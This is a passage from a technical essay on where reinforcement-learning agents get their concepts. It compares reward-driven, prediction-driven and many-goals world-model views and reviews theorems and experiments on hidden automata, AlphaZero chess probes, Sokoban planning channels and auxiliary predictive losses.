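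Another commenter expected this to fail in the limit of full optimization. Othello is deterministic and players can see the full game state, so the commenter argued that all sufficiently trained agents would converge on the same optimal solution and ignore any board state that doesn't affect reward. Freezing the old layers wouldn't help, because the new layers could ignore the irrelevant parts of the old layers' output. The commenter imagined a version of Othello with a button on the first turn that wins the game. The optimal agent would press it and never learn anything about Othello. Chess endgame databases are a real example, since they play perfectly but contain no recognizable concepts of chess.

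Turner thought this was a strong claim and asked for evidence that deep RL converges in this way. He pointed out that many different networks can implement the same optimal policy, some with a world model and some with shortcuts, so optimal behavior does not determine what is inside the network. He thought it more useful to ask which circuits training tends to produce from a given starting network. This seems right. The reward signal also fades as an agent approaches optimal play, so reward alone does little to remove whatever the agent no longer needs.

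The argument also depends on how varied the agent's experience is, and the button removes the need for a world model by removing that variety. An agent that always faced the same predictable opponent could memorize one winning sequence of moves, but one that had to beat every possible opponent would meet a huge number of positions, and a single disc can change the best move in many of them.

The second Othello network is weak evidence about reward. It learned by predicting moves in records of championship games, not by earning reward for winning, and it trained on far fewer games than the first network.

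The commenter who made this argument expected it to apply less outside simple problems like Othello, because most agents would stop well short of full optimization and keep traces of the world models they started with. A large language model put in control of a robot would probably never train long enough to lose most of its irrelevant knowledge, because it has so much capacity and its earlier training favored keeping a wide range of abilities. Turner likewise noted that developers don't train language models to convergence, since that would be a poor use of computing power. The commenter worried more about distillation, in which developers train a small, specialized model to copy a large one's behavior on a task. The small model might lack a concept of harm that a safety method detects in the large one. Developers could prevent this loss by adding an objective that requires the model to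 reconstruct the state of the world.

### What the view predicts

If reward decides which concepts survive, changing an agent's reward should change which concepts a probe can read from it. Suppose researchers train two identical agents in the room with the lamp, but the lamp's color affects the reward for only one of them. A probe should read the color well from that agent and poorly from the other. If the researchers then swap the rewards, the probe's accuracy should fall in the first agent and rise in the second. The fall would probably be slower, because reward directly trains an agent to start using the color, while forgetting it depends on weight penalties or competition from other concepts. Both effects should be stronger in small networks and after long training on a narrow task.

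If prediction forms the concepts instead, the lamp should remain readable in both agents when they also learn to predict their camera frames, whichever reward they receive.

If the lamp stayed visible, this would be a poor test, because a probe might read its color from the camera image even after the image had passed through a network with random weights. Showing the lamp once and then hiding it would be better, because the agent would have to remember the first color and track the alternation.

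Changing the reward should also change the boundaries of concepts. If glass imitations earn the same reward as diamonds, the agent can treat the two as the same thing, and a probe trained to distinguish them should do badly. Once the imitations stop earning reward, the distinction should appear. But if the agent never encounters glass during training, reward doesn't determine whether its concept of a diamond includes glass, so the view doesn't predict either outcome.

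## The view that pursuing many goals well requires a world model

An agent rewarded only for collecting diamonds can ignore a lamp that has no effect on diamonds. If people may also ask it to switch the lamp off, or to leave the room while the lamp is red, it has to keep track of the lamp too. The third view of where value-relevant concepts come from holds, more generally, that the more goals an agent can pursue well, the more it must know about its environment, until it has in effect learned a model of the whole environment. Reward training that produced such an agent would have taught it much of what prediction teaches, so it would matter less whether reward training or prediction came first.

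This view rests mainly on theorems, which start from what an agent can do and derive what it must know.

### What competent agents must encode

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a single decision. The environment is a network of variables, some of which cause others, and the reward depends on the decision and some of these variables. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing the value of one variable, and tells the agent what changed. They assume that the agent decides optimally after every such change and every random mixture of changes, that its decision doesn't affect the environment, and that the best decision depends on how the environment works. They prove that, except in rare, finely balanced cases, one can then work out from the agent's decisions the causal structure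 and probabilities of all the variables that influence the reward.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition that the agent needs to know how the reward's immediate causes affect the reward, then how other variables affect those causes, and so on.

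The proof varies the probabilities of two possible changes and finds the point where the agent's decision flips. Suppose that giving a drug is right after change A and wrong after change B, and that the doctor stops giving it once the chance of B reaches 25%. At that point, 0.75 times the benefit under A equals 0.25 times the harm under B, so the harm is three times the benefit. Enough comparisons of this kind reveal the whole network. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the method may miss weak causal links. The theorem covers only variables that affect the reward, directly or indirectly.

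Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

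The proof treats such goals as bets. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.7. The agent can achieve its goal either by reaching that state at most k times in ten tries or by reaching it more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. An optimal agent bets on "more than 6", which has a 65% chance, over "at most 6". It also bets on "at most 7", which has a 62% chance, over "more than 7". The switch between k = 6 and k = 7 shows that the probability is about 0.7. Repeating this for every action and state recovers the full set of transition probabilities P, each with an error of at most

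√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the error is at most 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent this competent might therefore not know that the rare transition can happen. Agents that pursue only one-step goals need not know any of the probabilities, because choosing one action over another shows at most which is more likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

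*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) derives a similar result from simpler bets. An optimal agent facing the same 0.7 probability would bet on three successes in a row (34%) over a single failure (30%), but on a single failure over four successes in a row (24%). Those two choices show that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent allowed to do worse than that could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing about the probability.

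Real agents are rarely competent at every goal of a given depth. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee put no useful limit on the error. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. But good average performance doesn't ensure that every transition can be recovered accurately. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that unless an agent has some minimum level of competence on the relevant goals, its policy is not enough to identify individual transitions.

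### Recovering probabilities from Q-values

These proofs vary the agent's tasks and examine its choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from Q-values, which many RL agents learn. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its policy. RL normally uses the environment to work out Q-values. Letcher and colleagues reverse the calculation to infer the environment from Q-values.

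Suppose an action leads to state 1 with probability p and to state 2 otherwise, and brings no immediate reward. If the two states have values V₁ and V₂ and the discount factor is γ, then

Q = γ[pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂]

With γ = 0.9, V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 0, this reduces to Q = 0.9p, so a Q-value of 0.63 for the action implies p = 0.63/0.9 = 0.7. If both states are worth 1, the Q-value is 0.9 for every p and can't be used to recover p, which is another case of value equivalence. A second reward that gives the two states different values would make p recoverable.

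Now suppose the action has three possible outcomes, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. A Q-value of 0.63 then means that p₁ + 0.5p₂ = 0.7. The probabilities could be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, or 0.4, 0.6 and 0, among many other solutions. Suppose the agent has also learned Q-values for a second reward, under which the middle outcome is worth 1 and the others 0. If the action's Q-value under that reward is 0.36, then p₂ = 0.36/0.9 = 0.4, and only the first solution remains. Each reward gives an equation in the same probabilities, and enough independent equations determine them uniquely.

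Training on one reward with more policies or discount factors may not resolve the ambiguity. If the agent stays forever in whichever of the three outcomes it reaches, collecting a fixed reward there, changing the policy or discount factor leaves the outcomes' values in the same proportions. Letcher and colleagues prove that for some environments with four or more states, no single reward identifies the transition probabilities, even given the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor.

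How many rewards are enough depends on how random the environment is. In a finite environment with arbitrary randomness, almost any set of rewards is enough if it has as many rewards as there are states. If each action has at most N possible outcomes, N − 1 rewards are enough when the possible outcomes are known, and 2N − 1 when they aren't.

In a deterministic environment, a single reward is almost always enough, because each Q-value only has to be matched to one next state. The exceptions include some ordinary rewards. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, all squares equally far from the exit have the same value, so they can't be told apart from the Q-values. Adding a little random noise to the reward breaks the ties, but the resulting differences are small, so the Q-values must be very accurate. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and four actions, if arriving in one state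 is worth only 0.01 more than arriving in another, the proof guarantees recovery only when the Q-values are within about 0.001 of their true values.

The two-outcome example has the same problem. If the Q-value is off by 0.05, the estimate of p is off by about 0.06 when the states are worth 1 and 0, but by 0.56 when their values differ by 0.1. An agent's Q-values therefore give the most information about distinctions that make a large difference to value under at least one of its rewards.

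In experiments, far fewer rewards were often enough. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions. They then fitted a separate world model to the agents' Q-values, using the known rewards and policies. The Q-values were poor, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at new goals, including reaching a given joint velocity, although none of the training rewards depended on velocity. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better also yielded more accurate models.

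In a second environment, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, one agent trained on four position goals and another on four velocity goals. The models extracted from the two agents differed from each other about 42 times less than either differed from the real dynamics. This supports the idea that agents with different goals can learn the same model. But the two models share most of their mistakes, so some of the agreement may come from the extraction method or the type of network.

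The results are less surprising because Q-values are predictions of future reward. If each state has its own reward, equal to 1 whenever the agent arrives there, the Q-values are forecasts of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. Learning them is a form of predictive training, even though every training signal is a reward. An agent with a single reward learns only one such forecast.

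### Whether encoded knowledge is a concept

The theorems are about policies and Q-values, which can encode something even if no concept of it appears in the agent's activations. In the example with ten tries, an agent could store the right bet for each k in a table without representing the number 0.7. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

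There is some reason to expect a real network to learn more than a lookup table. The number of possible goals grows very quickly with depth, while the number of transition probabilities stays fixed, so a network with limited capacity would do better to store the probabilities and work out the bets from them. Letcher and colleagues cite environments in which the transition function needs an exponentially smaller circuit than the optimal Q-values do. This doesn't show that training finds the compact solution, but researchers can check that with probes and steering. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to a result about representations. It proves that an agent with low average regret on certain families of tasks must have predictive internal state. But these tasks consist of predicting the outcomes of actions, so an agent that earns reward on them is being trained to predict.

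Another gap is that the 2025 theorem recovers the probabilities of moving between states but takes the states themselves as given. It can show that an agent's policy encodes a 70% chance that digging leads to the state "diamond in hand", but not how the agent recognizes a diamond from camera images or whether it would count a glass imitation as one.

Cifuentes's extension of the theorem to partly hidden environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so after the first move, acting at random is as good as anything else. The agent only has to know which bet is better, and as Cifuentes notes, it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Such an agent knows the odds of reaching a diamond, but it could not tell from its observations that a diamond is there. That knowledge is too little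 for the kind of concept that Turner wanted his agent's values to refer to. If the goals referred to observations instead, the agent might not need to know the hidden world.

The theorems also don't show where an agent's knowledge came from. A language model that pursues many goals well after RL may have learned everything it needed during pretraining. Richens and Everitt also note that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't mean that training on a simple reward will produce one. For example, if two variables always appear together in the training data, the data may not be enough to tell which causes the other, no matter how much reward depends on knowing. The third view therefore applies most directly to agents that become competent at many goals through reward alone.

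### Where the three views disagree

The views make different predictions on five points:

| Disputed point | Prediction forms concepts and reward chooses | Reward decides what forms and survives | Many goals require a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reward alone teaches | A few concepts, slowly | The distinctions that affect the best action, and little else | Little beyond the task if there is one goal; a broad world model if there are many |
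| What prediction adds | Most of the concepts | Extra concepts that fade if reward does not need them | Faster learning, but less new knowledge as goals become more varied |
| Whether fine-tuning with reward creates concepts | Rarely; it mostly recruits existing ones | Yes, when the task needs a new distinction | Yes, when new goals depend on facts the model lacks |
| What retains a concept | Continued prediction, or inertia | Reward for decisions that use it | Continued training on any goal that needs it |
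| What fixes attachment | Which existing concept best fits the rewards | Reward, which also reshapes the concept | Left open, because the goal is an input |

The second and third views are hard to tell apart in an agent with one narrow goal, since both allow it to ignore most of its environment. They differ more clearly in how they explain an agent that learns about something its rewards never depend on. The arm that learned about velocity is an imperfect example, because velocity affects where the fingertip goes next and so is relevant to the reward. A lamp that affects neither the reward nor anything else in the room would be a stricter test. If an agent trained only on reward learned to represent the lamp, neither view would explain why.

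To distinguish the first view from the third, researchers need to study agents that have never had predictive training, varying the number of goals while holding the amount of experience fixed. If the third view is right, the agents' world models should improve as the number of goals increases. If the first is right, their world models may improve somewhat, but an agent that also learns by prediction should still have a much better one.

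The third view explains the least about attachment. Its agents are given goals from outside, and a complete world model would be equally useful to an agent that wanted diamonds and one that wanted glitter.

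## What agents trained only on reward learn to represent

The three views disagree about what reward can teach an agent that starts from random weights and has no predictive training stage. In experiments, some such agents learned to evaluate chess positions or to plan how to push boxes around a maze. Others never learned to tell whether a count was odd or even, although their reward depended on it.

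### Tracking a hidden machine

The clearest failures come from Allchin's hidden machines, two of which appeared earlier in the discussion of probes. Each machine is a finite automaton, with a few states and a fixed table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. The agent picks about half of the symbols, and the environment picks the rest at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step and how many steps remain. It earns 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 if not. The agent never sees the machine's state, but the symbols so far determine it, so a network with enough memory could always track it.

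Because Allchin knows each table, the best possible play can be calculated. Let V(q, r) be the probability of ending in an accepting state, under best play, from state q with r steps left. With no steps left, V is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. Otherwise

V(q, r) = c · max V(q′, r − 1) + (1 − c) · mean V(q′, r − 1)

where c is the probability that the agent controls a step, and the maximum and the mean run over the states q′ that the possible symbols lead to.

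The parity machine, for example, accepts if the number of 1s is even. An agent that tracks the parity always succeeds when it controls the last step and succeeds half the time when the environment does. Each case is equally likely, so the best possible success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Allchin reports every agent's reward as a share of the best rate, so random play, which succeeds half the time, scores 67%.

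The probe gap is the accuracy of a linear probe for the machine's state minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. To check that the network had enough capacity, Allchin trained the same kind of network to identify the true states directly, and it did so perfectly, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. Limited capacity therefore wouldn't explain why an agent of this kind failed to encode the state after RL.

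A2C and PPO gave very different results. A2C is a basic policy-gradient method with a critic, and PPO is a stronger one that makes several limited updates from each batch of experience. The mod-3 machine reads a binary number and accepts it if it is divisible by 3.

| | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Mod-3: reward | Mod-3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
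| A2C | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, five times the training | 0.67 | +0.02 | 0.95 | +0.34 |
| PPO | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |

Agents with an extra loss for predicting the true state reached gaps of +0.28 on parity and +0.36 on mod-3. Agents trained on reward alone eventually learned nearly as much on mod-3 as those trained with direct labels, but A2C never did better than random play on parity.

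Allchin's candidate explanation is that reward carries almost no information about early actions. Once a random symbol follows an action, even and odd are equally likely, so the final reward no longer depends on what the agent did. Allchin proves a bound for machines like parity, assuming an agent that does not yet react to later symbols. With s steps still to come, the expected learning signal for an action is at most a constant times

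(c + (1 − c)σ)^s

where σ measures how much of the difference between states can survive one random symbol. For parity σ is 0, so with c = 0.5 the bound falls to about 0.1% of its initial value after ten steps. For the mod-5 counter σ is about 0.81, and 37% remains. The last action is no easier to learn from. The right symbol there depends on the parity, so an agent that doesn't track parity does equally well with either one. The bound does not make learning impossible, since an agent could remember a random symbol and replay it to cancel its effect.

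Allchin compared PPO's probe gap with that of agents also trained with the true-state loss, and found that larger counters were harder for PPO. PPO's gap was 99% as large on the mod-3 counter, 52% on mod-5 and 31% on mod-11, although the decline was not perfectly steady.

Parity and these counters are permutation automata, meaning that no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Different states therefore stay different whatever symbols follow, so the agent has to keep a running count. In other machines, a symbol can send different states to the same next state, so the last few symbols may be enough to identify the current state. To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin trained five PPO agents on each of 153 new, randomly generated machines. A machine counted as a failure if its probes achieved, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over always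 guessing the most common state. The agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the other 50 machines. With a more flexible probe, 103 of these 106 machines still counted as failures.

To test whether the agents had dropped only distinctions that made no difference to good play, Allchin merged states that had the same value and the same best actions at every possible number of remaining steps, then scored the probes again. No machine changed category. The agents' probe gap was also only +0.03 on the checksum used in product barcodes, a rule from outside the laboratory that has permutation structure. By contrast, all seven machines that Allchin extracted from records of real processes, such as loan applications and hospital billing, were learnable, and none was a permutation automaton.

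An agent can earn a high reward without encoding the state if it doesn't need the state to do the task, as the theory of value equivalence allows. But if an agent doesn't encode the state and earns little reward, it has failed to learn the task. Nearly all of Allchin's failures were of this kind. Across the 106 failed machines, the median reward was 48% of the best possible, and reward reached 85% on only two. The results are therefore poor evidence that training on reward makes agents discard information they can do without, and better evidence that it can fail to teach them what the task requires.

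Allchin also tested whether prediction would help on the mod-5 counter, where PPO alone earned a reward of 0.50 with a probe gap of +0.17. Each observation now included an extra symbol that identified the machine's new state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. Agents trained on reward alone then earned 0.90, with a probe gap of +0.38. Adding a loss for predicting the extra symbol before it appeared raised these to 0.93 and +0.47. Most of the gain therefore came from including the symbol in the observations, and reward was enough to make the agents use it. The loss mattered more on sequences longer than any in training, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80. When the extra symbol was pure noise, training the agents to predict it did not help.

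Pretrained language models, unlike agents trained only on reward, start RL with representations learned from text. Allchin gave a mod-5 task with eight symbols to a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Before any RL, a probe read the state with an accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.20 by chance. PPO left the state about as readable as before and did not improve the reward. In some runs on a mod-7 task, reward collapsed to below the level of random play while the state stayed readable.

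### AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learns chess without human examples by playing against itself, starting from random weights. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses both, along with the rules of chess, to look ahead. Training adjusts the network so that its move suggestions match the search's move probabilities and its estimates match the results of the games.

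McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the network. They scored positions from 100,000 recorded games using the evaluation functions of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a piece is pinned. They trained linear probes to predict these scores from each layer of the network at many points in AlphaZero's training. As controls, they trained the same probes on the raw board and on random targets.

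Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. By step 64,000 of a million, probes on the tenth layer and later explained more than 75% of its variance. Many other concepts began to emerge around step 32,000, and a second training run developed in much the same way. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network was looking ahead to some extent before any search.

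A few concepts, many of them about pawns, never became readable. Others, including threats and the balance of pieces, were easier to read in early layers than in later ones. The network may discard this information after using it, which would fit the view that training on reward preserves only what is needed for decisions. It may instead store the information in a form that linear probes miss. McGrath and colleagues also caution that their probes don't show whether AlphaZero uses a concept.

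Schut, Tomašev and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts that human experts lacked (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for directions in the activations that were stronger along the preferred line. Many such directions could be specific to one position, so they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each candidate, and kept a candidate only if that version then chose better moves in similar positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them at least as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

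Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, and all four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Four players are a small sample, but together with the test on the earlier network, the result suggests that at least some of these directions encode usable knowledge that did not come from people.

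### Planning without an explicit model

Unlike AlphaZero, a model-free agent has no built-in rules to search with, and no part of it is designed to predict the next state. Researchers have nevertheless found plans inside model-free agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

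Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent agent on 250 million steps of the game. Its memory is laid out like the board, with one set of activations for each square. For each square, they probed for the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Probes on the activations predicted these directions far better than probes on the picture of the board. The decoded directions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

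The decoded plans improved when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before its first move. During training, the plans became decodable at about the time the agent began to solve more levels when given this extra time. To test whether the agent uses the plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to mark the long route as the plan. Editing the plan for the agent's own path made it solve the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits. Editing the plan for box pushes did so in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. This is much stronger evidence that an agent uses what it represents than the AlphaZero probes provide.

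In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar agent. They found 59 channels, each a grid of activations covering the board, that hold the planned moves. For example, in a channel for pushing right, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will go right. The weights connecting these channels extend a route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. These weights encode how each move changes a position, so they are part of a world model in the sense used here, although the agent was not explicitly trained to learn one.

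When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the 59 channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. They found the same structure in four more agents they trained separately. By strengthening the weights that extend routes, they also got an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

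In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to survive in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid with food, water and predators. The agents saw only a small part of the grid at a time, and their reward depended on keeping health, food, water and energy above half. In each new arena, they explored in widening loops, then returned to places where they had found food, favoring those with more food and fewer predators. From the network's current state, a linear decoder could estimate the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future.

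In a later account with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the forecasts striking because the agent was not explicitly trained to plan or model the environment. But it did have an extra loss for predicting its current position. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed that loss, the decoder did no better than chance, even though the agents moved in much the same way. Reward alone therefore produced most of the foraging behavior but not a decodable map. The Sokoban agents are better evidence of which representations reward can form.

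### What the actor and the critic learn

Even the Sokoban result leaves open which part of RL did the work. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied serves as both policy and critic, so learning to predict reward may have helped to form the plans. To separate these influences, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the actor, or policy, and the critic a network each. They trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and measured how much information each network held compared with a shared one:

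| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| The current level | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The last row measures how well a network captures the way one situation leads to the next. The critic kept far more of this information than a shared network did, and the actor lost nearly all of it. Separating the networks also improved performance, even compared with a shared agent that had four times as many parameters.

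Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line, accepting good ones and rejecting defective ones. The most compact representation that still allows perfect decisions has just two states, "accept" and "reject". It leaves out the part's shape and how many parts are still to come, and it does not help predict the next part. The critic needs the number of remaining parts because that affects how much reward is still available. But the critic's most compact representation merges all situations with equal expected reward, so it does not show whether to accept the current part.

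The table shows that the actor unexpectedly gained information about future reward even though it no longer shared a network with the critic. Garcin and colleagues traced this gain to the training data. The critic's estimates still affect how the policy changes, and the new policy visited situations that revealed more about future reward. The actor extracted nearly the same share of the available information as before. A critic can therefore influence which concepts the actor learns just by changing the situations the actor encounters.

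These findings make the contrast between reward and prediction less clear, because an agent trained only on reward may get most of its knowledge of how the environment changes from its critic, which is trained to predict future reward. The actor fits the reward side of the contrast better, since it keeps the information its choices depend on and drops much of the rest.

### Why the results differ

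Part of the disagreement arises because some training methods are stronger than others. A2C and PPO had the same network and reward on the mod-3 counter, but only PPO learned the state within the original training budget. A failed run therefore doesn't show that reward can't form a concept. More training doesn't always help, as A2C's runs on parity show.

The amount of feedback also differs greatly. Allchin's standard PPO agents played about 384,000 episodes, each with a reward of 0 or 1, so the rewards carried at most 384,000 bits. The AlphaZero version that McGrath and colleagues studied trained on a million batches of 4,096 positions, or about 4 billion examples including repeats. Each example included the result of the game and a full set of move probabilities from the search. This is closer to predictive training than to the sparse reward in Allchin's task, except that AlphaZero generates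 its own targets. Allchin found a similar effect on a small scale. With extra rewards calculated from the machine's true state, the probe gap on parity reached +0.30, compared with at most +0.20 for PPO with only the final reward.

Self-play keeps the feedback useful. An agent learns little from reward once it reliably wins, but AlphaZero's opponent improves along with it, so games stay close and new weaknesses still affect who wins. Random noise in its choice of moves also varies the positions it sees.

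The structure of the task also affects what an agent learns to represent. In Sokoban, a push has the same effect anywhere on the board, and the agent's network applies the same weights at every square, so it can learn the rule once and use it everywhere. The agent also sees the whole board, whereas an agent on the parity task has to keep the count in memory. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a second game, but they regard it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A small change to a task can also make a hidden state easier to learn. When Allchin gave agents on the mod-5 counter an action that leaves the state unchanged, their reward rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe gap rose from +0.17 to +0.27.

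The remaining factor is how often the best action depends on the concept. On the assembly line, the number of remaining parts never affects the right decision, so the actor can ignore it. In Sokoban, a box's destination can affect almost every move. Parity falls in between. The agent needs it to play optimally, but under the task's rules, parity determines the best choice only on the last step, and only if the agent controls that step. An agent can therefore need a concept to succeed but get very few opportunities to learn it from reward.

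## What changes when prediction is added to reward training

Researchers can add prediction to an agent that learns from reward by giving its network a second output, which uses the same features as the policy to predict something, such as whether a lamp will be red in the next camera frame. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L = L_reward + λL_prediction

The second term is an auxiliary loss, and λ sets how much it counts. The shared features receive the sum of the reward signal and the prediction signal derived earlier:

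A(a − p)w + λ(y − q)u

Suppose the policy gives the lamp feature a weight w of 0, while the prediction output gives it a weight u of 2. If that output gives red a probability of 0.7 and the lamp does turn red, the feature receives a signal of 0.6λ, all of it from prediction. The auxiliary loss can therefore sharpen a concept that reward doesn't yet affect, and the policy may start to use the concept later. The two signals can also conflict. Flawed diamonds that earn no reward still appear in the next frame, so reward may train a diamond feature not to respond to them while prediction trains it to respond.

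An auxiliary loss can also affect the shared features indirectly, by changing which situations the agent encounters, as the critic did in Garcin and colleagues' experiments. Researchers can block the direct effect by stopping the gradient, so that an output learns from the shared features but can't change them.

### Auxiliary tasks in mazes and grids

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, gave an actor-critic agent three extra tasks and called the result UNREAL. Only one of the three adds a new prediction target, and that target is reward. The agent uses three recent frames to classify the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare in these games, so Jaderberg and colleagues chose the training examples so that half contained a reward. This task trains only the agent's image-processing layers, not its memory.

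The second task trains the critic further on stored experience. The third, pixel control, divides the screen into a 20 × 20 grid and trains the agent to learn which actions would change the pixels in each cell the most. Pixel control is reinforcement learning with invented rewards, but the learned Q-values predict how much each cell will change.

On 13 levels of a 3D maze game, the three tasks together raised the average score from 54% to 87% of a human expert's. UNREAL also needed about a tenth as many steps to match the original agent's best performance. On three of the levels, Jaderberg and colleagues tried other auxiliary losses. An agent that had to reconstruct its camera image learned faster at first than an agent with no auxiliary loss, but finished with a lower score. They suspected that reconstruction made the agent concentrate on walls and floors, since rewarding objects were rarely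 in view. Predicting changes in the pixels worked better than reconstruction, and learning to control those changes worked best.

These experiments measured scores, so they don't show which concepts the auxiliary tasks produced. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) examined the features directly in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, using agents that had to find a hidden reward on an 8 × 8 grid. The agents mostly learned from data collected by a random policy, so the auxiliary loss could not change the data, and any difference between the agents came from the loss's direct effect on the network.

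The network trained on reward alone devoted more of its representation to squares near the goal. When a loss for predicting its own next internal state was added, the representation reproduced the layout of the whole grid. Both kinds of agent learned the task when the shared layer was large, but the predictive agents did better when it was small. This counts against a simple version of the capacity argument, which holds that prediction takes up space better used for earning reward. The reward-only networks also had more units that never activated, so they weren't using all their space. However, the grid contained little that was irrelevant to finding the goal, and the benefit of prediction disappeared as movement became more random.

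Fang and Stachenfeld then froze the shared layers, moved the goal and retrained only the part that estimates value. Among the predictive agents, those that had learned to predict further ahead adapted faster.

### Asking an agent about its surroundings

An earlier experiment comes close to the test with the hidden lamp. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) placed agents in an L-shaped room containing objects of 50 types, such as chairs and teddy bears, in 10 colors. An agent saw the room through a first-person camera and earned a reward of 1 whenever it visited an object for the first time. Once it had visited them all, the rewards reset. The reward depended on where the objects were and which ones the agent had visited, but not on their type or color.

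One agent learned from reward alone. Two others also had to predict what they would see several steps ahead, given their own actions. The first used a contrastive loss called CPC|A, which requires the agent to distinguish between the true future observation and observations from other episodes. The second, SimCore, had to generate the future image.

At the end of each episode, a separate network took the agent's memory state and a question in English, such as "What shape is the red object?", and gave a one-word answer. If the object was out of view by then, the agent had to have remembered it. Das and colleagues stopped this network's gradient from reaching the agent, so the agent learned nothing from the questions. For comparison, they tested an agent that saw only blank images and one that did learn from the questions.

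| Question (accuracy in %) | Blank images | Reward only | CPC | SimCore | Trained on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the object with a given color | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Color of the object with a given shape | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Whether a given shape is present | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Number of objects of a given shape | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| Number of objects of a given color | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
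| Shape of an object near another | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| Color of an object near another | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All question types | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

The overall figures include two other types of question, about whether the room held equal numbers of two things. SimCore beat the reward-only agent by only 3 percentage points on each type.

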